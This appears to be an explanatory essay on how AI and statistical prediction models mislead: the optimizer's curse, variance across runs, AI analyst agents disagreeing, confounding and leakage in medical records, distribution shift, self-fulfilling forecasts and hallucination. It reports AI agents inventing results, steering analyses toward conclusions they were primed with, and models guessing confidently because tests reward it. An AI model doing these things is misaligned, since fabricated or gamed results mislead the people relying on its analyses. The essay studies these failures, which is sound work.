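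Critics of the essay mostly accept the formula and object to the word "most". Whether most findings are false depends on the values of R and bias, which Ioannidis assumed and which differ greatly between fields. The formula also treats all positive findings alike, although a result that barely passes the significance test is much weaker evidence than one that passes by a wide margin. These objections are fair, and they also apply to the 10% in the readmission example. Someone with a better estimate of the base rate should use it.

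### Choosing the winner

Instead of a yes or no, people more often ask a system for several options with an estimate for each, then choose the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. This happens because the highest estimate is likely to be one that was too high by chance.

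Suppose a model proposes 20 programmes that each have a true effect of zero, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one. The 20 estimates will average out near zero, but the highest will be 1.87 on average. With three programmes the highest would average 0.85, and with a thousand it would average 3.24. Considering more programmes therefore makes the best one look better, even when none of them works.

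Real options do differ in value, which makes the problem less severe. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen.

Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. Let μ be the average true effect of such options, τ the standard deviation of their true effects, and σ the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess at the true effect is

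μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ)

The fraction in brackets is how much of the gap between the estimate and the average one should believe. Suppose that programmes like the phone call have no effect on readmissions on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the model's predictions are typically off by 2 points. The fraction is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so a predicted fall of 3 points becomes an expected fall of 0.6. There is still about a 75% chance that the programme helps at all, but less than a 1% chance that it achieves the full 3 points.

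The adjustment can also change which option is best. Suppose a careful trial with a typical error of half a point predicts a fall of only 1.5 points for another programme. Its fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and its expected fall is 1.2 points, twice that of the programme that looked best.

In practice, σ is harder to find than τ. The hospital group can estimate τ from trials of similar programmes, but it can know the size of the model's errors only if someone has compared the model's predictions with results. The formula also assumes the bell curves, so it discounts very high estimates too much in a field where a few options are far better than the rest.

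Exact checks avoid the problem. When Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, σ is zero and the fraction is one, so it does no harm to generate a thousand attempts and keep one that passes.

### One answer is one draw

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question twice can produce different answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions, written in families of four close variants.

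The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers counted a success only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 86%. Each of the five solved some version of every problem at least once, so the models had the ability but did not use it reliably. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

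These questions are harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. But with other questions too, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. If a plan depends on 20 answers and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 54%.

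On hard problems the variation is larger. In an experiment in *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 20 problems three times each, with different random noise each time. It solved seven every time, seven once or twice, and six never. A single run would have given a reasonable idea of its overall success rate, but the result on about a third of the problems was partly luck.

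A system can also look best by luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six combinations of a coding agent and a model on a prediction task. (An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The best and worst combinations' average scores differed by less than a single combination's scores typically varied between runs.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

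If the hospital group starts making calls, it may ask an AI agent to analyse the results. It will then have to watch for a subtler kind of variation, in which answers differ but are all defensible because they depend on choices such as whether to include patients who never picked up the phone or to count a planned return for surgery. Human researchers disagree over such choices too. In a well-known project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not.

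Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one about referees, and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. Even among the analyses that passed, some supported the hypothesis and others did not, and on a question about television news the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive.

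Smaller choices can have similar effects. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) used six models to make 480 attempts at a routine task with Canadian government appointment records. The results differed even between runs with identical settings, mainly because the models sorted records and treated missing values differently. In most runs, the models found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few runs might have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that similar choices mattered when agents tried to reproduce a published survey analysis. The number of respondents differed by up to about 1,000 between runs, which the study traced to choices that the original paper had not documented but the original researchers' code would have settled.

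Some disagreements arise because analysts interpret the question differently. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, asked 150 agents how trading volume in a large American stock fund had changed over ten years. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both can be correct, since the share price can rise while fewer shares are traded. On a question with one obvious measure, agents from two companies agreed almost exactly.

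Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the spread in the agents' results. Written reviews by other AI agents left it almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it within some measures, but largely because the agents imitated them. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

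An analyst's expectations can bias the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposite beliefs on disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents tended to reach the conclusions they had been given. This happened to a lesser degree even when the researchers scrambled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer still passed 86% of the 160 reports. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 31 of those, most of the panel found no major error.

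Bertran and colleagues found that describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, whereas telling agents to look for support made a large one. Belief mattered more in Miao and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their agents searched more. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one, so a reader of the final report doesn't see the other 99 results. The two sides' results were almost the same in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. Choosing which model to report widened the gap further. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, with the agent's expectations helping to select the reported result.

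Repeating the analysis can expose this problem, and each analysis in that experiment took only about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues suggest running many analyses and reporting how extreme the chosen result is among them. The hospital group could do this on old records to find out which choices change the answer, then settle those choices before the calls begin. Agreement between the runs would suggest that the answer doesn't depend much on the choices that varied, but it wouldn't rule out an error that all the runs share.

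### When the odds are better

An endorsed proposal can still be likely to work if the base rate is high or the system is good enough at telling working proposals from failing ones. If the base rate is 90%, as it might be for routine software repairs, a proposal endorsed by the system in the opening example has only a 3% chance of failing. Even when nine out of ten proposals are bad, an endorsed proposal would have a 90% chance of working if the system still endorsed 80% of the proposals that work but only 1% of those that fail.

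A good record on the same kind of problem is better still, because it removes the need to estimate a base rate and the model's skill at rejecting bad answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations right, so someone with a similar calculation can start from a success rate near 98%. The record has to include the failures and come from similar problems. If randomised trials had tested the last 50 readmission programmes that the model endorsed, and 40 had reached their targets, the hospital group could reasonably give the phone calls about an 80% chance of success.

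## How do flaws in the data turn into harmful advice?

A model can describe its training data accurately and still give harmful advice. The data come from patients who received a certain kind of care in certain hospitals, where staff recorded only some information. Giving advice requires predicting what will happen to other patients if they receive different care.

The usual accuracy test does little to reveal the problem. Developers set some records aside before training and then measure how well the model predicts them. These held-out records come from the same source as the rest, so they mostly have the same flaws. A common measure for forecasts is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

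### Confounding in pneumonia records

In the best-known case, a research project in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

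The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Asthma affected both the treatment and the risk of death, so it was a confounding factor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma would die 20% of the time at home but only 5% of the time in intensive care. The hospital sends all of them to intensive care, so its records contain only the 5% death rate. A model trained on those records correctly predicts that 5% of asthmatic patients will die under current care, and a hospital that uses it to decide who can safely go home will choose them first. Of every 100 asthmatic patients it sends home, 20 will die, compared with five in intensive care.

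The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell from the networks what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe to send home because they had received unusually intensive care. In the logistic regression, changing one weight corrected the asthma error.

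To expose this kind of confounding, someone with medical knowledge has to look at how each factor changes the forecast and ask how patients with that factor were treated. Caruana and colleagues did this with a newer type of readable model, trained on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested on another 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In this case, the readable model was also slightly more accurate than two standard methods that are much harder to read.

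The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous, but other patterns are less obvious. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict deaths in hospital and found that a superficial injury to the cornea was its 17th most important factor. They suggest that staff tend to record such a minor injury when a patient is in no great danger. The patient's general condition would then affect both what staff record and whether the patient survives.

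Whether a model is good depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under current care. But it needs repair before it guides treatment, because treatment decisions change that care.

### The wrong target

People often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something they can measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most and assumed that these were the sickest. The developer used the next year's medical spending as a proxy for sickness.

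Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, average spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year less than on White patients. A score that predicts spending accurately will therefore rank Black patients as healthier than they are, even if, like this one, it doesn't use race as an input. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

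Checking the score against costs, the target it was built to predict, would have revealed almost nothing. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers found the flaw by comparing the score with illness separately for each group. The same test works for other targets if someone has measured the outcome that matters for at least a sample of people.

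The researchers then simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict, which a real forecast can't do. Retraining the model gave a smaller improvement. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict cost and 26.7% when it was trained to predict chronic conditions.

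Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

The choice of target is still a problem in 2026. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits, using three established definitions of sepsis. The definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hospital has to decide which patients it wants to find before these figures are of much use.

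Models are also commonly trained to reproduce human experts' decisions. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (2026) describes models that learned to reproduce clinicians' diagnoses. In a blinded comparison, clinicians judged the models' recommendations much as they judged other clinicians' decisions. According to the study, however, the models may also have learned clinicians' tendency to miss delirium, heart failure and depression in older people. Reviewers with the same tendency would be unlikely to notice these missed diagnoses.

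### Leakage

Leakage means a model's training or test data contain information the model wouldn't have in real use. Leakage makes a poor model look excellent, so people adopt it and may stop using something better.

Diagnosis codes are a typical source of such flaws, because hospitals finalise them for billing after a patient has left or died. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die in hospital, and 12 of them have a code for palliative care, as do eight survivors. A model that flags everyone with the code finds 60% of the deaths with only eight false alarms. But on the day of admission nobody has the code yet, so the model flags no one.

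Ramadan and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They trained models only on the diagnosis codes from a hospital stay and predicted death during that same stay. The AUC was about 0.97, higher than published models had achieved with far more information about the patients. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The researchers then reviewed 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict events during a stay. In 37 of them (40%), the models used codes from that stay, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

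The problem goes well beyond medicine. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected earlier reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the count in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* was 648 papers across 30 fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four claimed that complex models did better than logistic regression, and only those four had leakage. In three of them, the researchers had mishandled missing values. Two of these had reused a dataset with the gaps already filled, and one had filled the gaps in the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. The fourth used inputs that partly stood for the outcome. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared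 in three papers, and in the other it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC.

Researchers can test for this kind of leakage by checking when each input became available and removing any that arrived after the moment of prediction. A label such as "present on admission" can look safe even though staff add it after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on the time at which the record system stored each item. For other kinds of leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan list 21 questions about how researchers separated the training and test data, chose the inputs and selected the test cases. Answering them would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but an outsider can't verify the answers without the code and data.

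Language models have a version of the same problem when test questions and their answers appear in the training text. First Proof avoided it by using unpublished mathematics.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it is used for. A hospital outside the training data may have sicker patients, slower laboratories or different record-keeping, so the same score can mean something else there.

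The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is the standard historical example. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a test on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospital found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, catching only 33%. It still raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient who had sepsis.

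Distribution shift may explain only part of that drop. Epic trained the model to predict sepsis as clinicians recognised it, dated from when they intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a different definition and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted, so the wrong training target also contributed to the drop. Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

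By Bayes' rule, a change in the base rate alone can make a model's alerts less reliable. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients, about 25% of its alerts are right in a hospital where 6.4% of patients develop sepsis. In a hospital where 1.8% do, only about 8% are right, so staff there would have much more reason to ignore them.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, performs better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the new version on its own past records. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients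 flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

The differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to flag every patient with a score above 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set the threshold at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. The study also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients developed sepsis within the first hour, before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable score.

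Hospitals can test for distribution shift by measuring the model's performance on recent local patients before relying on it, and by continuing to measure it afterwards. Dutta and colleagues took the first step by hiding the model's scores from clinicians, and saw no decline in performance during the nearly six months of their study. Neither their study nor the one by Wong and colleagues measured whether the model saved lives.

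### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also be accurate because people acted on it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer centre wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving it to the patients it would have helped.

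The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group and doubles it in the second.

| Tumour | Forecast of survival to six months | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths. It also makes the two groups differ more, which raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

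The model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived, so checking calibration would reveal that something had changed. But calibration can't serve as a safety test either, because a model that helps patients must also lose its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its adoption was no use for treatment decisions, since either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect.

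Suppose the hospital group's model gives certain patients a 40% risk of readmission, nurses help those patients, and only 15% return. The forecast looks badly wrong because the help worked. A group that judged the model by its accuracy might abandon it.

The proofs cover a simple case with two kinds of patient, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanging mix of patients. In the researchers' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling forecasts also appeared without extreme treatment effects. Doctors do use forecasts in this way, for example in small-cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with poor prospects.

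Recent discussions mostly rely on hypothetical cases too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant recipients, nobody will find out when ECMO has improved enough to save them. Real cases are hard to document because a hospital that stops treating a group also stops recording how that group does with treatment.

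*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also suggests looking at patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Looking at those patients brings back confounding, since doctors probably treated them because they saw some reason for hope.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that randomly assigns which clinicians can see the model's forecasts. If patients of the clinicians with access do better, the model helps, regardless of how its AUC has changed. Comparing outcomes before and after adoption gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

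### Retracted and invented studies

Language models learn from published text, and some published studies are wrong or fraudulent. When a journal retracts a study, copies can remain online, along with the reviews and news stories that repeated its result.

Suppose a trial reports that a phone call from a nurse halved hospital readmissions, and the journal later retracts it because the researcher had invented the patients. If 200 web pages repeat the result and three mention the retraction, a model trained on those pages will have seen the result presented mostly as fact. It may recommend the calls without naming the trial. Asking for more evidence might not help, because the model could cite two reviews that both include the retracted trial.

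The hospital group can test the advice by asking the model which trials support it, then looking up each one on the journal's site and checking for a retraction notice. It should then check whether the conclusion still holds without the retracted trials. It should also exclude any study that nobody can find, because the model may have made up the reference.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

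In the invented pneumonia example, the hospital needs to know that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home, but its records show only that 5% die in intensive care. The typical error in estimating that 5% is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 asthmatic patients and about 0.2 points with 10,000. The extra data make the hospital more certain of the death rate in intensive care, but don't show what the rate would be at home. This is an instance of the limit that Sosa and Betancourt proved.

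Adding more of the same data doesn't fix the other flaws either. More bills still measure spending rather than illness, and more diagnosis codes still arrive after discharge. More records from one hospital don't describe another hospital's patients, and records from before a model's adoption can't include its effects. More copies of a false claim may even make the advice worse. Different kinds of data can help, such as a randomised trial, direct measurements of illness or records from the hospital that will use the model.

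High accuracy on held-out data doesn't show that acting on a model's predictions helps, because the outcomes in that data followed decisions made before the model was in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that, in their setting, a model's accuracy on past records has no bearing on whether adopting it harms patients. The effect depends on whose treatment changes and how the treatment affects them.

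### What better methods can repair

Some of these faults are fairly easy to fix once someone finds them. Developers can remove inputs that arrive too late, and Epic's second version shows that a redesigned model with local tuning can do much better than the first.

A better target can also help, as retraining the health score to predict chronic conditions did. But a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. Using the score to decide who gets extra help also still assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from it, which only a comparison of patients with and without the help can confirm.

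Causal methods address that question directly. They estimate each kind of patient's outcome with and without the treatment, rather than predicting what will happen under usual care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that this requires either large, good randomised trials with detailed information about the patients, or ordinary records with no unobserved confounding. No unobserved confounding means that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, perhaps even how ill a patient looked on arrival. Researchers can't tell from the records alone whether this is true.

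These methods also need some patients of each kind to have gone without the treatment. In the invented example, every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, so no method could work out the 20% death rate at home from those records alone. If doctors had sent a few asthmatic patients home, they would probably have chosen the mildest cases, whose death rate would have been lower than the rate for all asthmatic patients sent home. Systems that learn treatment policies from hospital records have the same problem.

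## Why do models state wrong answers with confidence?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. A model would produce some false statements even if its training data contained no errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models fresh from pre-training and argues that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

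In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know.

### Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one

A pre-trained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can turn it into a true-or-false classifier by choosing a cut-off and accepting as true the statements with a probability above it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must generate many false statements.

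Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Half of the statements in the classifier's test come from the training text and are all valid. The other half are picked at random from E. The cut-off is 1/|E|. The classifier can make a mistake by rejecting a valid statement or accepting a false one.

- It accepts a false statement. The model must then write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it turns up there.
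- It rejects valid statements. Suppose it rejects 20% of them, which adds 10 percentage points to its error rate because valid statements are half the test. If the model's probabilities match the training text, about 20% of what it writes also falls below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for very little of that 20% when false ones greatly outnumber them, so nearly all of it is false.

Together these give

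error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training text. It measures a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a model states in words. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions as long as a gap remains.

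For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is therefore wrong on half of the test. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

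### Facts that appear only once

Telling correct statements from incorrect ones is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and impossible for an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

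The theorem uses the facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how much is missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 20%. In the same way, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many future questions will be about people who don't appear there at all. The theorem therefore holds even if the model remembers every fact that appeared once.

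The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to write it. The training text must consist of error-free questions and answers, with the same mix of questions that users will later ask, and the model must be calibrated in the sense above. A correction for limited data weakens the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but by only half a point with a billion. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contain falsehoods or state the same fact in several ways.

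The bound does not predict errors about national capitals, which appear so often in training data that models rarely get them wrong. It also does not explain why models have so often invented references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

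### Why guessing scores better

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40. If it guesses instead, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers.

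Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know". Even that one, WildBench, may mark an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

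o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With instructions to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. o4-mini had scored higher originally because it guessed more often.

### When an answer is worth giving

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than the zero for abstaining only if p + pL > L, that is, if

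p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. They propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the penalty so that the model can adjust to it.

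The same rule applies to someone deciding whether to act on an answer. The hospital group's programme had a 31% chance of working after the model endorsed it, or odds of 4 to 9. If the only choices were to adopt it untested or do nothing, adopting it would be worthwhile only if the harm from a failure were less than four ninths of the benefit from a success.

### Four models under a penalty

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

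| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would have rejected it. (It can't catch an error that the model makes both times.)

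The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models did respond to the stakes. But they didn't respond enough with penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

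The negative marks in First Proof's third batch work in a similar way. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that each of the five problems Anthropic's Siege declined counted as zero. If every answer scored either +1 or −1, three right and two wrong would total +1, while four right and six wrong would total −2. A count of right answers alone would rank the second result higher. First Proof nevertheless put such a count, "up to 9/10 problems", in the headline of its announcement.

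### Is scoring really the cause?

The theorem explains why hallucinations arise in pre-training, but people mostly use models that have also gone through post-training. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Its δ is close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also points out. The theorem doesn't explain why it survives post-training.

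The SimpleQA experiment only partly supports the scoring explanation. It shows that accuracy scores would count against one method of reducing errors, but not that such scores made these models guess. The comparison also slightly favours open rubrics, because when there was no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with a different one, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and didn't abstain. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, which trains such models and publishes their scores.

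Another possible cause is training on human preferences, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point to in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. If people prefer answers that sound sure, that training will produce them, whatever the leaderboards reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found evidence, in six models that anyone can download, that training a model to follow instructions worsens its calibration and that the chat format worsens it further. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when the format marked it as their own than when the identical answer came from the user. A user can therefore paste an answer back as if the user had written it, then ask how likely it is to be right, which improved calibration by up to 26%.

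These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the main cause is how tests score answers, changing a few influential tests could make confident wrong answers much less common. If the main cause is people's preference for confident answers, developers would also have to change how they collect and use those preferences.

A model with a search engine can look up facts that someone has written down, such as a birthday, instead of remembering them. But OpenAI says that some questions have no available answer, however good the search. For example, no document contains the effect of a nurse's calls in a hospital group that has never made them.

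Models also make errors with the right documents in front of them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six companies' leading models 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, along with tools for searching and reading them. The models got 83% to 89% right when given only the relevant documents, but 67.5% to 80.5% when given the full set, even though they made more searches. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy with the full set ranged from 38% to 71%. An audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on the automatic marking, so small differences between the models mean little. Still, even the best model got about a fifth of the questions wrong with the full set, which contained the answers.

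### How far stated confidence exceeds accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap was larger on the hardest questions, while the models were often underconfident on easy ones.

To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability.

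| Required precision | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence fell as problems got harder, but not by enough. People show the same pattern. This makes a model's confidence least reliable on hard problems, where users most need it. On this test, confidence was much closer to the success rate for five reasoning models than for the other six models. The five averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% success rate, while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% success rate.

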